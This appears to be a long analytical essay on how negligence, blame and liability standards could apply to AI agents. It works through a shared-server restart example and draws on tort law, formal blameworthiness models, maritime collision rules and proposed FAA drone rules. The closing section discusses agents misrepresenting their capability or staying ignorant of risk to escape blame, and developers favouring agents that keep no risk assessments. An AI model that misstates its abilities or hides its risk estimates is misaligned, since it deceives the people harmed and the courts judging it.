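The server example partly supports this worry. Under a pure own-capability standard, a firm that uses the weak agent for 1,000 restarts spends nothing on checks and owes nothing for the 10 jobs it destroys. If the firm switches to the strong agent, it must spend 1,000 on checks, while others receive the entire benefit of 5,000. Under a common level of 3%, with or without the one-way adjustment, the same switch would save the firm 4,000, because the weak agent would cost it 10,000 in damages and the strong one would cost it 6,000, made up of 1,000 in checks and 5,000 in damages.

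Kolt also worries partly about how agents are labeled. If the standard depended on what an agent could actually foresee, a developer would gain nothing by selling a highly capable agent as general-purpose.

### Blame as a number

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a way to calculate how much blame an agent deserves, on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation starts from what the agent believed before it acted. Let *δ* be the amount by which some alternative action would have lowered the probability of the harm, or 0 if it would not have lowered it. The degree of blameworthiness is then

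*δ* × (*N* − extra cost) / *N*,

where the extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost than what the agent did, or 0 if it would have cost no more. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the highest result counts.

Whoever makes the judgment chooses *N*, which must be larger than the cost of any available action. In one example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Doing so would have lowered the probability of Tom's death from 1 to 0, yet people do not usually blame someone in Bob's position. If *N* is only slightly larger than the cost of Bob's sacrifice, the fraction is close to 0 and so is the blame. A larger *N* gives less weight to cost.

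On the server, the alternative was to check first, which would have cost 20 and removed the risk. With *N* at 1,000, the fraction is 980/1,000, or 0.98. The weak agent's blameworthiness is 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098, and the strong agent's is 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098. A different *N* would change both figures but not their ratio. If *N* were 25, for example, they would be 0.002 and 0.02.

These figures don't determine whether an agent was negligent. The weak agent gets a little blame even though its restart was an accident under the Hand formula, and no fixed cut-off would make the two methods agree. If the check had cost only 5, the weak agent's expected loss of 10 would have made it negligent under the Hand formula, but its blameworthiness would have risen only from 0.0098 to 0.00995. The size of the loss affects blameworthiness only if someone takes it into account when choosing *N*.

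The result depends much more on whose beliefs go in.

| Beliefs used | Weak agent did the harm | Strong agent did the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The harm-doer's own | 0.0098 | 0.098 |
| The other agent's | 0.098 | 0.0098 |
| A common level of 3% | 0.0294 | 0.0294 |

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, point out that the definition works with anyone's beliefs. Two agents that accept the definition could therefore assign amounts of blame that differ by a factor of ten.

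### Agents that are to blame for their own ignorance

An agent's actual beliefs are sometimes the wrong basis for judging it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a driver who runs over a pedestrian after drinking several bottles of beer, and who may have sincerely thought an accident unlikely. They also describe a doctor who gives a drug he honestly believes is harmless to a patient with a heart condition, and the patient dies. The literature that came with the drug warned about that condition, but the doctor was too lazy to read it. They would judge the doctor by the probability of harm he would have assigned if he had read it.

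The same correction applies to the strong agent if it never thought about running jobs. According to its actual beliefs, a check would have prevented nothing, so using those beliefs would make its blameworthiness 0. An own-capability standard has to use the 10% estimate the agent would have reached if it had thought about running jobs.

It is harder to say how far back to look for chances the weak agent had to learn of the risk. Suppose a guide to the server explains the traffic pattern that the strong agent noticed, and the weak agent never read it. If the guide was too difficult for the weak agent, its blameworthiness stays at 0.0098. If it could have understood the guide, it could have reached the 10% estimate, which would raise the figure to 0.098, provided it also had some reason to read the guide. Learning the pattern would have been worth up to 4,000 over 1,000 restarts, but an agent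 that had never heard of the pattern could not have known that. An instruction from the server's owner to read the guide first would have been reason enough, while the guide's presence among ten thousand other files would not.

This applies the own-capability standard a second time, to the earlier choice that left the agent ignorant. The drunk driver could not judge the risk well at the wheel, but he could have done so before he started drinking. So the standard can handle culpable ignorance, though the inquiry takes longer. Some ignorance is not the agent's doing. If its deployer never gave it access to the guide, the standard should be applied to what the deployer could foresee.

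### Several agents at once

The formula gives odd results when many agents cause a harm together. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish and concludes that his own restraint would make no difference, so they all overfish and the fish die out. Under the formula, each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0, although the group is clearly to blame. More accurate beliefs would not change this result, because the fishermen's predictions were correct. The same problem arises when 100 AI agents overload a server because each expects the others to do it anyway.

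Friedenberg and Halpern first assign blame to the group as a whole by comparing what happened with what its members could have brought about by coordinating. The harder it would have been to coordinate, the less blame the group gets. The fishermen deserve little blame as a group if no two of them speak the same language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame by the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint total. Each member's share is the average of what they add when they join the group, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

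In one example, five members of a seven-person committee vote no on a bill that needs four votes to pass. One of the five believed that each other member had a 60% chance of voting yes, that members could raise those chances by pressuring one another, and that changing her own vote would cost her 2,000. Her blameworthiness is about 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500, her blameworthiness would have been 0.120. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still has a blameworthiness of 0.022, because she too could have pressured her colleagues.

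The group's blame also depends on whose beliefs are used to calculate it. It is 0.390 using the first member's beliefs, but 0.317 using those of a colleague who expected pressure to work less well. The colleague's own share, 0.079, is slightly higher than the first member's because her vote mattered more if pressure did little. AI agents that disagree about how much they could have influenced one another would also disagree about the group's total blame.

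*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, May 2026) presents a model in which an agent's capability directly affects its share of responsibility. For example, two self-driving vehicles approach a junction in the snow, and each can brake or not. If they brake, the first still has a 20% chance of failing to stop, and the second has a 60% chance. They collide if neither stops.

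Suppose neither vehicle brakes, so a collision is certain. The probability of a collision would have been 0.2 if only the first had braked, 0.6 if only the second had, and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both had. Braking by the first vehicle would have lowered the probability by 0.8 if the second did not brake, and by 0.48 if it did. The average, 0.64, is the first vehicle's share of responsibility. The same calculation for the second vehicle gives reductions of 0.4 and 0.08, and a share of 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that they would have collided even if both had braked, and neither vehicle is responsible for that.

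Both vehicles did the same thing, but the first has more than twice the responsibility because it was better able to stop. Mu and Najib also consider a case in which the second vehicle could always stop. That vehicle could then have ruled out the collision by itself, so they think it reasonable to hold it more responsible than the first, even if both followed the same strategy. If neither braked, their method would assign 0.6 of the responsibility to the second vehicle and 0.4 to the first.

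Mu and Najib's model is about the ability to prevent harm more than the ability to foresee it, and they do not claim to have formalized moral responsibility. The probabilities describe the vehicles and the road, regardless of what either vehicle believed. If the second vehicle could always stop but could not detect the first, its share of responsibility would still be 0.6, whereas under an own-capability standard it would have an excuse. Mu and Najib suggest that agents could choose actions by subtracting a penalty for their share of responsibility from the reward they expect. This would give the vehicle with better brakes more reason to use them, if it could detect the other vehicle.

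## The view that the agent better placed to prevent harm answers for it

An agent that loses a job to a restart could often have saved its work beforehand. Applying a common standard or an own-capability standard means first judging the agent that did the restart, and only then, if at all, considering what the victim could have done. Applying a better-placed-agent rule means comparing the two agents, so either may have to answer for the loss, even if its abilities were ordinary.

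The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the economic case for this view in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted the law to keep the combined cost of accidents and their prevention low. One way is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the accident for the least money. That party will then take the precaution if it is worth taking and otherwise accept the loss. The cheapest cost avoider need not be the injurer. Economists treat the party's identity as a question of fact to settle for each accident or class of accidents, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's work.

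In the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 restarts each destroy a job worth 1,000 unless someone prevents it. Suppose the other agents run 700 jobs in the same period and can protect each one by saving it regularly, at a cost of 10 per job. The table shows the cost of precautions plus any remaining losses.

| Who takes precautions | Weak agent restarts | Strong agent restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10,000 | 10,000 |
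| The restarting agent | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| The jobs' owners | 7,000 | 7,000 |

The owners are better placed to prevent the harm than the weak agent, which would have to check every restart. The strong agent is better placed than the owners, because its 50 checks cost only 1,000 and prevent half the losses. So far this view looks like the own-capability standard, which also excuses the weak agent and requires the strong one to check.

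The two views lead to different answers if saving costs less. At 2 per job, the owners could protect everything for 1,400, far less than the 6,000 that the strong agent's restarts would cost even with its checks. The owners would then be better placed to prevent the harm, even though the strong agent could foresee a 10% risk and the owners may not have known that a restart was coming. A more capable agent is often, but not always, better placed to prevent a harm.

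### Taking others as they are

Calabresi's argument treats injurers and victims alike. American courts do not, according to "Negligence and Accommodation", a paper by the legal scholar Avihay Dorfman that Jotwell reviews. When courts decide whether victims took enough care of themselves, they make allowances for physical disability. Dorfman found no case in which a court had made the same allowance for someone who injured another person. (The deaf person who need not listen for a train before crossing the tracks is a potential victim.)

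Dorfman thinks the difference reflects a moral commitment to respect other people by taking them as they are, including their limited ability to protect themselves, instead of pretending that they are all standard reasonable people. The reviewer gives the example of someone digging a ditch outside their house. The danger to passers-by depends on whether they can see and, if they cannot, on whether they use a cane or a guide dog. How much care the digger should take therefore depends on what passers-by can do and are likely to do.

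On the server, a strong agent would owe extra care to a weak agent that cannot save its work or understand a restart notice. The strong agent could not excuse itself by pointing out that an ordinary agent would have saved its work. But the weak agent would get no allowance for its limits when it restarted the server and destroyed someone else's job. Calabresi would agree that the strong agent should check, but only if checking was the least burdensome way to protect the job. Dorfman's reason does not depend on that condition.

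The reviewer finds Dorfman's principle too broad, since nobody has to accommodate racist preferences or people too lazy to learn how to do dangerous things safely. The reviewer would limit the allowance to significant, identifiable impairments. Whether a weak AI agent's limits would qualify is unclear. The agent may be unable to save its work only because its deployer never gave it permission to write files, and other agents could reasonably object to working around a limit that the deployer could easily remove.

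### Which vessel gives way

Ships have long followed a version of the rule that the agent better placed to prevent harm answers for it. Rule 18 of the international collision regulations, as reproduced in Nautical Know How's *Rule 18*, requires a vessel under power to keep out of the way of a sailing vessel, and both to keep out of the way of a vessel that is fishing. All three must keep out of the way of a vessel whose work restricts its ability to maneuver, such as a dredger, and of a vessel "not under command", which cannot maneuver as the rules require because of an exceptional problem such as engine failure.

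The order follows ability only roughly. A sailing dinghy can turn much faster than a loaded tanker, yet in open water the tanker has to keep clear because it is under power. (Other rules override Rule 18 in some places. In a narrow channel, the dinghy must not impede a ship that has no room to leave it.) Rough categories have the advantage that crews can recognize them from the lights or shapes vessels display. Two crews can therefore work out who must turn without knowing how skilled the other is or how good its radar is. They would find Calabresi's comparison much harder to make in the few minutes before a collision.

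The other vessel still has duties, which Rule 17 sets out in stages. According to Officer of the Watch's *Colregs Rule 17 Action by Stand On Vessel* (2016), it must at first keep its course and speed. It may act as soon as it becomes apparent that the vessel required to give way is not doing so. If the two get so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone, the other vessel must do whatever will best help to avoid it.

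Practical Boat Owner's *Stand-on vessel* explains that keeping course makes a vessel easy to avoid, whereas two vessels that both turn may hit each other. It adds that the regulations do not give any vessel a right of way. The rule for the last stage became stricter in the 1970s. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) told mariners that the new Rule 17 would require the stand-on vessel to act "to avoid" a collision then, and would also let it act somewhat earlier than before. The give-way vessel must still keep out of the way, as the American inland version of the rule states in FindLaw's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)*.

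AI agents could divide their duties similarly. An agent that can postpone a restart would give way to an agent running a job it cannot pause. The job's owner could normally rely on the restarting agent to ask about the job first. If the server announced a restart and nobody had asked, the owner could object or save its work. Once it was too late for the other agent to stop the restart, the owner would have to save what it could. An owner that watched the countdown and did nothing would bear part of the loss, much as the owner of the *Anna C* did for leaving nobody aboard. An agent that could not understand the announcement would need a different arrangement.

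### The American drone proposal

U.S. aviation regulators have had more trouble deciding who is better placed to prevent harm. Small drones currently have to give way to all other aircraft, according to ASSURE's *Right-of-way Rules*. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) included a different rule for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight in its proposed Part 108 regulations.

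These drones would generally have the right of way over crewed aircraft. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice asking for further comments, lists four exceptions. The drone would have to yield to any aircraft that was broadcasting its position electronically, or that was taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. It would also have to yield over the most densely populated areas and in the controlled airspace around busier airports.

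The duty would therefore depend partly on what the crewed aircraft's pilot had done to make the aircraft detectable. A drone can avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position much more easily than one it has to detect with its own sensors, and some commenters called such sensors prohibitively expensive. The FAA considered requiring all crewed aircraft to broadcast their position below 500 feet but was concerned about the cost and burden. It instead proposed letting pilots choose between broadcasting and giving way.

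The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) objected that right of way should continue to depend on maneuverability. Many drones can stop and hover or change direction abruptly, which most airplanes cannot. AOPA also doubted that pilots could give way to something they would rarely see. It cited a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University that modeled encounters near airports and put the chance of spotting a small drone far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for the kinds that hobbyists fly. At least 17,000 American aircraft have no electrical system and cannot carry the standard broadcasting equipment. Pilots also cannot tell from the cockpit when they enter an area in a different population density category, so their duties could change without their knowing.

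The drones would also be hard to detect electronically. AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) reports that the proposal would bar them from using the standard broadcasting system, because the FAA fears that too many transmitters would overload the system's frequencies.

AOPA is probably right about the encounter itself. A pilot who cannot see a drone is in no position to avoid it, and giving that pilot the duty may leave nobody able to prevent the collision. The FAA's approach makes more sense for the earlier decision about whether to carry a transmitter. If a cheap one is available, the pilot may well be the cheapest cost avoider. The FAA plans to set requirements for a portable, low-cost device, and AOPA supports the idea, but wants drones to be able to detect silent aircraft everywhere, since transmitters fail and some pilots will not carry one. It would make the drone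 operators pay for this as the newcomers. (AOPA does allow that a crewed aircraft might sometimes give way to a drone hovering in place to inspect something, if the drone was easy to see.)

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way, and in January 2026 the FAA asked for more comments on how crewed aircraft could make themselves detectable. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final text was still under White House review on December 3, four days before the legal deadline. Nobody outside the government can yet say whether the final text keeps the four exceptions.

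Agents on a server could use a similar rule. An agent that posted a notice of its running job could recover the loss if another agent ignored the notice. Without a notice, it would run the job at its own risk. This would work only if weak agents could post notices and every agent that could restart the server could read them.

### Paying without an inquiry into foresight

After a collision at sea, someone still has to decide whether each crew followed the rules. Strict liability makes that unnecessary because care is no defense. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff connected strict liability with the better-placed-agent rule in "Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts" (1972). They proposed that, instead of applying the Hand formula itself, a court should decide only which party was best placed to weigh precautions against expected losses and act on the result. That party would bear the loss and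 could work out for itself which precautions were worthwhile. A victim who was the best-placed party would recover nothing.

Suppose the strong agent has to pay for every job its restarts destroy. It will make its 50 checks without anyone having to prove that it could foresee a 10% risk, and its total cost will be 6,000. If it learns to catch 8 of the 10 endangered jobs with the same number of checks, its cost will fall to 3,000, so it has a reason to improve its foresight. Under an own-capability standard, catching 3 more jobs would save it nothing, because it would not owe anything for the jobs its checks missed.

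The agents could still disagree about which of them was in the best position to decide. The strong agent knows which restarts look dangerous, but the job's owner knows whether the job is worth 1,000 or 10. Choosing a rule in advance, such as "whoever restarts the server pays", would avoid this disagreement, but sometimes the wrong agent would pay.

Strict liability also leaves open how to divide a loss that two agents cause together. Suppose one agent turns off the automatic backups and another restarts the server, and the job would have survived either action alone. Splitting the loss equally can discourage both agents from taking care, even though it seems fair. If a job worth 1,000 has a 3% chance of being lost, the expected loss is 30, so it is worth one agent spending 20 on a check that would prevent the loss. But each agent expects to pay only 15, so neither checks. Making one agent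 liable for the whole loss would solve this, but someone would have to choose which one.

When courts divide losses by fault, a natural measure is how far each party fell short of the care it owed. Di, Chen and Talley (2020) point out in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* that this measure fails when nobody fell short. In one earlier formula, a driver's share is the gap between that driver's care and the required care, divided by the sum of both drivers' gaps. Suppose the required level is 10 and the drivers' care levels are 6 and 8. The gaps are 4 and 2, and the less careful driver sensibly pays two-thirds. If their care levels are 14 and 12, the gaps are again 4 and 2, but the more careful driver pays two-thirds.

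Under strict liability, agents that took every reasonable precaution would often still have to divide losses, so they would need a measure that does not depend on fault. They could divide the losses by each agent's ability to prevent the harm, as Mu and Najib did for the two vehicles in the snow, but they would then have to agree on what each agent was able to do.

### Injuries that developers did not foresee

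In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) proposes relaxing, but not removing, the role of foresight in American lawsuits against developers whose autonomous AI agents injure people. In one example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer may argue that nobody could have predicted this particular error.

Whether that argument ends the case depends partly on the state. An American court first decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. In making that decision, Oregon courts in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable, while New York courts look closely at the circumstances and may dismiss a claim before a jury hears it. Abungu wants courts like New York's to treat any personal injury as foreseeable at this stage if it results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of a developer's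 autonomous agent. (A misaligned agent pursues something other than what its developer intended.) This is much less than strict liability, because the patient's family would still have to show that the developer was careless, and the developer could still argue that the death was not a foreseeable consequence of its conduct.

Abungu argues that developers make their agents unpredictable by choosing performance over transparency, and so should not benefit from that unpredictability. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object generally to leaving foreseeability out of the question of duty, arguing that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter later in the case, and that developers might respond by choosing more transparent designs.

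The reply is only partly convincing. Abungu mentions decision trees and small neural networks as alternatives, but neither could do the work of a present-day AI agent. Developers do decide what to test before release and when an agent is ready, and they are much better placed than a hospital patient to learn what kinds of mistakes it makes. The proposal would not help the owner of a lost job, because it excludes purely economic losses.

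### Whether protected agents grow careless

If the better-placed party always pays for the harm, the other party may stop taking care, a problem economists call moral hazard. Di and colleagues modeled this problem on roads shared by human drivers and fully automated cars. If 20% of the cars are automated and cars meet at random, 64% of encounters are between two human drivers, 32% between a human driver and an automated car, and 4% between two automated cars.

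In the model, more care by either side makes a crash less likely and less severe, but care is costly. Human drivers can be more careful around one another than around automated cars, because the model assumes they can tell the two apart. The manufacturer sets its cars' level of care by choosing how good their sensors are. A lawmaker chooses the liability rule, anticipating how the manufacturer and the drivers will respond, and the manufacturer also anticipates the drivers' response.

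In simulations with numerical examples, Di and colleagues found that human drivers could become less careful if they thought the roads had become safer, and that the choice of liability rule made an important difference to the outcome. Because the study did not observe drivers, it shows that carelessness can follow from plausible assumptions, but not how common it would be. Di and colleagues cite earlier analyses with similar results. In one, human drivers followed the car ahead more closely and reacted more slowly as automated cars became more common. In another, pedestrians crossed recklessly because they expected automated cars to stop.

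Drivers and pedestrians have a reason to be careful even when they expect compensation, because money doesn't fully make up for an injury. An AI agent that recovers the full 1,000 for a lost job has no such reason to protect the job, so the problem may be worse among AI agents than among road users.

The usual reply is that a victim who was also at fault should recover less. Suppose 100 of the 700 jobs run for several days, and saving each of these costs 10. These long jobs account for 4 of the 5 losses that the strong agent's checks miss, and none of the losses that the checks prevent. If the strong agent pays for everything, the owners have no reason to save, and the total cost is 6,000. If the owners save the long jobs, the total falls to 3,000: 1,000 for checks, 1,000 for saving and 1,000 for the one job still lost.

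The penalty for not saving need not be severe. Each long job has a 4% chance of destruction, or an expected loss of 40. If an owner that failed to save lost 30% of its compensation, as Imbree did, not saving would cost it 12 on average, more than the 10 that saving costs. A 20% reduction would cost it only 8, so it would not save. The size of the reduction also matters in the model of road traffic. Di and colleagues assumed that the law already divided losses by fault, so shared fault prevents carelessness only if the lawmaker chooses the details well.

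A duty like the stand-on vessel's helps in a different way, because it applies when the weaker party can see that the other has failed to act. A weak agent would not have to predict every dangerous restart, but it could not ignore one that the server had announced. The duty should also fit the weak agent's abilities. According to Jotwell, American courts increasingly consider individual shortcomings when they divide a loss by fault, even though they judge negligence by a common standard. A weak agent that misunderstood an announcement could then keep more of its compensation than a strong agent that understood it and did nothing.

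## Whether greater capability calls for more care or less

A skilled driver can operate a complicated safety device that would only distract a beginner, so it seems reasonable to expect the skilled driver to use it. The skilled driver is also less likely to crash at 40 miles per hour, so it seems reasonable to let them go faster. Greater capability therefore seems to justify more care with the device but less care about speed. Korsmo (2013), in *Lost in Translation*, explains the difference by distinguishing people who can take precautions more easily from people who cause less harm while taking the same precautions. Korsmo complains that legal economists have written almost entirely about the first kind of advantage, although the two kinds lead to "sharply different prescriptions".

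### Cheaper care and safer conduct

A small model shows why the prescriptions differ. An agent can take any amount of care, *x*, at a cost of *c* per unit. With no care the expected harm is *L*, and each unit removes the same fraction of whatever harm remains, so the expected harm after *x* units is *L* × e^(−*bx*), where *b* measures how effective the care is. The total to keep low is

*cx* + *L* × e^(−*bx*).

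More care is worthwhile as long as it removes more harm than it costs. A little extra care removes harm at a rate of *bL* × e^(−*bx*) per unit, which shrinks as *x* grows. The agent should stop when this rate has fallen to *c*, which happens at

*x* = (1/*b*) × ln(*bL*/*c*).

When *L* is 1,000, *b* is 0.1 and *c* is 10, *bL*/*c* is 10. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.30, so *x* is 23.0. The table compares this ordinary agent with two more capable ones.

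| Agent | Best level of care | Cost of care | Harm still expected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.0 | 230 | 100 | 330 |
| Care costs half as much | 30.0 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Half the harm at every level of care | 16.1 | 161 | 100 | 261 |

The agent that finds care less burdensome should take more of it, because some precautions that were not worth a burden of 10 are worth a burden of 5. The safer agent should take less, because each precaution has less harm left to remove. If it took 23.0 units of care like the ordinary agent, it would bear an extra burden of 69 to prevent 50 of harm. Its neighbors may object, since they can expect to lose 100 whether they share a server with the ordinary agent or the safer one, and only the safer agent benefits from its ability.

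Measuring care in minutes can also mislead. If an agent works twice as fast, each minute of checking does what two minutes did before. In the formula, *b* doubles to 0.2 and the best level of care falls to 15.0 minutes. Those 15.0 minutes do the work of 30.0 ordinary ones, so the agent gets more checking done in less time. When two agents' logs are compared, the shorter check is therefore not necessarily the less careful one.

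Ben-Shahar and Porat make the same distinction, between skill-based and risk-based tailoring, in their case for a personal standard of care. In their example, an accident costs $100. An average injurer can take low, medium or high care for $6, $16 or $26, which leaves a 22%, 10% or 2% chance of an accident. Care costs a skilled injurer half as much as an average one, and an unskilled injurer 50% more. At each level of care, a safe injurer creates half the average injurer's risk, and a risky one creates 50% more. The table gives the cost of care plus the expected harm, with the lowest total for each injurer in bold.

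| Injurer | Low care | Medium care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $28 | **$26** | $28 |
| Skilled | $25 | $18 | **$15** |
| Unskilled | **$31** | $34 | $41 |
| Safe | **$17** | $21 | $27 |
| Risky | $39 | $31 | **$29** |

Korsmo calls the two assumptions the standard model, in which skill makes care easier, and the inverse model, in which skill makes conduct safer. Ben-Shahar and Porat quote Korsmo's objection that the standard model, taken literally, would let bad drivers drive faster than good ones. The objection is fair for speed, since slowing down takes no special talent, but it is weaker for precautions that are harder for the unskilled.

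Many agents will be weak in both ways. Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that a doctor should take less of the precautions she is bad at and more of the others, to make up for the added risk to her patients. A weak agent that cannot interpret traffic patterns should not have to try, but it might have to restart the server only at quiet hours, or ask the other agents first. If only one precaution is available, the agent's lack of skill is a reason to require less of it and the greater risk is a reason to require more, and either reason could be the stronger one.

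Relaxing the standard for unskilled injurers may save nothing in practice, though the table might suggest that it saves as much as raising the standard for skilled ones. Unskilled injurers can choose to take less care than the standard requires. If courts require medium care but charge an injurer only for the harm that medium care would have prevented, an unskilled injurer can take low care for $9 and expect to pay $12 in damages, for a total of $21, which is less than the $24 cost of medium care. A skilled injurer has no reason to do more than the standard requires, so only a higher standard will lead them to take more care. Under this damages rule, the efficiency gain from tailoring care comes entirely from requiring more care of skilled and risky injurers.

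The difference also affects victims. If everyone takes medium care, skilled and unskilled injurers each have a 10% chance of causing an accident, but if care is tailored to skill, the chances are 2% and 22%. Tailoring care to risk narrows the gap instead, because the chance rises from 5% to 11% for less dangerous injurers and falls from 15% to 3% for more dangerous ones. So the earlier argument that a common standard lets agents plan around one another holds when agents differ in the cost of care, but tailored standards serve that purpose better when agents differ in how dangerous they are.

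### Better foresight

Foresight does not fit either model neatly. An agent that foresees more has the advantage of knowing which restarts need a check. But each check may take it as much effort as it takes any other agent, and it may do as much damage when it skips a necessary one.

Suppose a restart on a busy server has an average 3% chance of destroying a job worth $1,000, and a $20 check prevents the loss. An agent that cannot tell risky restarts from safe ones faces an expected loss of $30 per restart without a check, so it should always check. A second agent can identify the tenth of restarts that carry a 30% risk, and the rest are safe. It should check only the risky ones, at an average cost of $2 per restart.

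But the agent with foresight owes more care than the other agent in the restarts it identifies as dangerous, where the expected loss is 300. If each check catches 80% of the endangered jobs not yet found, the agent without foresight should check every restart once, which saves 24, but not twice, because a second check would save less than 5. The agent with foresight should check each dangerous restart twice, because the first check saves 240 and the second saves 48. It then spends an average of 4 per restart, compared with 20 for the agent without foresight, and expected losses are 1.2 instead of 6.

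Better foresight increases the total amount of care when an agent without it would rightly have done nothing. On the server in the earlier example, the average risk was only 1%, too low to justify any checks by the weak agent, so all 50 of the strong agent's checks were additional. Foresight reduces care when the weak agent would have had to treat every case as dangerous.

This complicates a rule such as "list the running jobs before restarting". On the busier server, the rule suits an agent that has to guess, but it would make the agent with foresight waste 18 per restart. Without the rule, an agent that skips nine checks out of ten will look reckless to neighbors that have to make all ten. It could record its risk estimate before each restart, but this would help only if the others could tell that the estimate was honest.

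### Care that works only if the other side matches it

So far, one agent's care has been useful whatever the other agent did. Baker and Parameswaran study accidents in which that is not so. In the extreme version of their model, the chance that a motorist hits a pedestrian depends on whichever of them takes less care, so any care the other takes beyond that level is wasted. A court knows what care costs each of them, but they are strangers and know only their own costs. Baker and Parameswaran (2023), in *Reasonableness*, conclude that the court should hold most people to a common standard, excuse the least able, and never ask more of the most able. This is the reverse of raising the standard for the skilled while leaving everyone else's alone. (American courts do some of both, as their treatment of children and experts shows.)

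An AI agent sending a file to another can attach a checksum, a short code that reveals whether the file has been corrupted, but this only helps if the receiver verifies it. If a verified checksum prevents an expected loss of 30 and attaching it is a burden of 20 in the same units, the sender prevents an average loss of 24 when 80% of receivers verify, but only 18 when 60% do. The server's owner can therefore excuse a few weak receivers from verifying, but if it excuses too many, even a very capable sender is right to stop attaching checksums.

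A restart is different because checking for running jobs protects them even if their owners do nothing. Agents can also exchange information about their abilities before a transfer, which a motorist and a pedestrian cannot do just before a collision. The result is a good reason not to demand unusual care in joint procedures between strangers, but it does little to excuse a strong agent that could have prevented the harm alone.

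### Whether capability is worth acquiring

The standard of care can also affect how capable agents become. In Ben-Shahar and Porat's example, training an unskilled injurer reduces total costs by $16, from $31 to $15, if the injurer takes the care suited to their skill before and after. But the injurer's own spending on care rises from $9 to $13, so they would have no financial reason to pay for the training. Under a common standard of medium care, the same training would cut the injurer's spending from $24 to $8, so the injurer's saving would equal the total saving.

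| Change in the injurer | Standard | Total saving | Injurer's own saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled to skilled | Own-capability | $16 | −$4 |
| Unskilled to skilled | Common | $16 | $16 |
| Risky to safe | Own-capability | $12 | $20 |
| Risky to safe | Common | $10 | $0 |

An earlier model in Endres and Friehe (2014), *The reasonable person standard*, reached a similar conclusion about skill. It showed that a common standard may give people a better incentive to invest in making care cheaper, even though a standard fitted to each person's costs produces better care in the meantime. Korsmo replies that the result depends on the kind of skill. The lower half of the table shows that a risky injurer who would have to take medium care even after becoming safe gains nothing from the change. Under a personal standard, the injurer gains $20, which is more than the improvement is worth.

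A personal standard can also give too little incentive to become safe, and Korsmo gives a numerical example in which the remedy is deliberate leniency. An unskilled injurer spends about $9 on care and leaves $10 in expected accident losses. Becoming skilled costs $7 and removes four-fifths of the accident losses at any level of care. The best care for a skilled injurer then costs about $3.50 and leaves about $4.50 in expected losses. Becoming skilled would lower the total cost from $19 to about $15, but the injurer would spend about $10.50 on skill and care instead of $9 on care alone, and so stays unskilled.

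Now suppose the court requires skilled injurers to take slightly less than $2 worth of care, which is too little for people with their skill. Becoming skilled now costs the injurer just under $9 in total, so it is worth doing. Expected accident losses are about $6.70, which brings the combined total to about $15.70, slightly more than the ideal but much less than $19. Even the victims gain, since they would have lost $10 to an unskilled injurer.

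The leniency is in effect a subsidy for becoming skilled, and the court would have to know roughly what the skill costs to set it. In this example, strict liability would do better and would need no subsidy. An injurer who had to pay for all the harm would compare $19 with $15, become skilled and then take the right amount of care.

Korsmo also accepts that a subsidy makes little sense when people have other reasons to acquire the ability. Developers have such reasons for most AI capabilities. They already spend enormous sums making agents better at predicting the effects of their actions, because customers pay for agents that can, so a lenient standard of care would add little incentive. A lenient standard might matter for narrower abilities that mainly protect outsiders, such as recognizing other agents' unsaved work on a particular server.

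### Looking weak and staying ignorant

An agent, or the firm behind it, may find it cheaper to change what others believe about its capability than to change the capability itself. Whether it would gain by understating or exaggerating depends on the kind of capability. In the model at the start of this section, the agent that pays half price for care ought to spend 150 on it. If it passed for an ordinary agent, it could spend only 115, and the expected harm to others would double from 50 to 100. An ordinary agent would instead gain by exaggerating. If it passed for the safer agent, it could cut its spending from 230 to 161, and the expected harm would rise from 100 to 200.

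Whether an agent can escape blame by claiming poor foresight depends on the average risk. Under an own-capability standard, an agent that destroys a job on the server with a 1% risk can escape blame by claiming that all restarts look alike to it. On the server with a 3% risk, the same claim would show that it was negligent, because an agent that cannot tell restarts apart should have checked them all. The agent would do better to claim that it can usually spot dangerous restarts but that this one looked safe.

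Developers can benefit as much from an agent's real ignorance of risk as from pretended ignorance, and real ignorance is harder to expose. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that an AI system's internal risk assessments can supply the probabilities and losses that the Hand formula needs, so a court would no longer have to speculate about them. This helps victims, but it gives developers a reason to prefer agents that never make such assessments or do not keep them.

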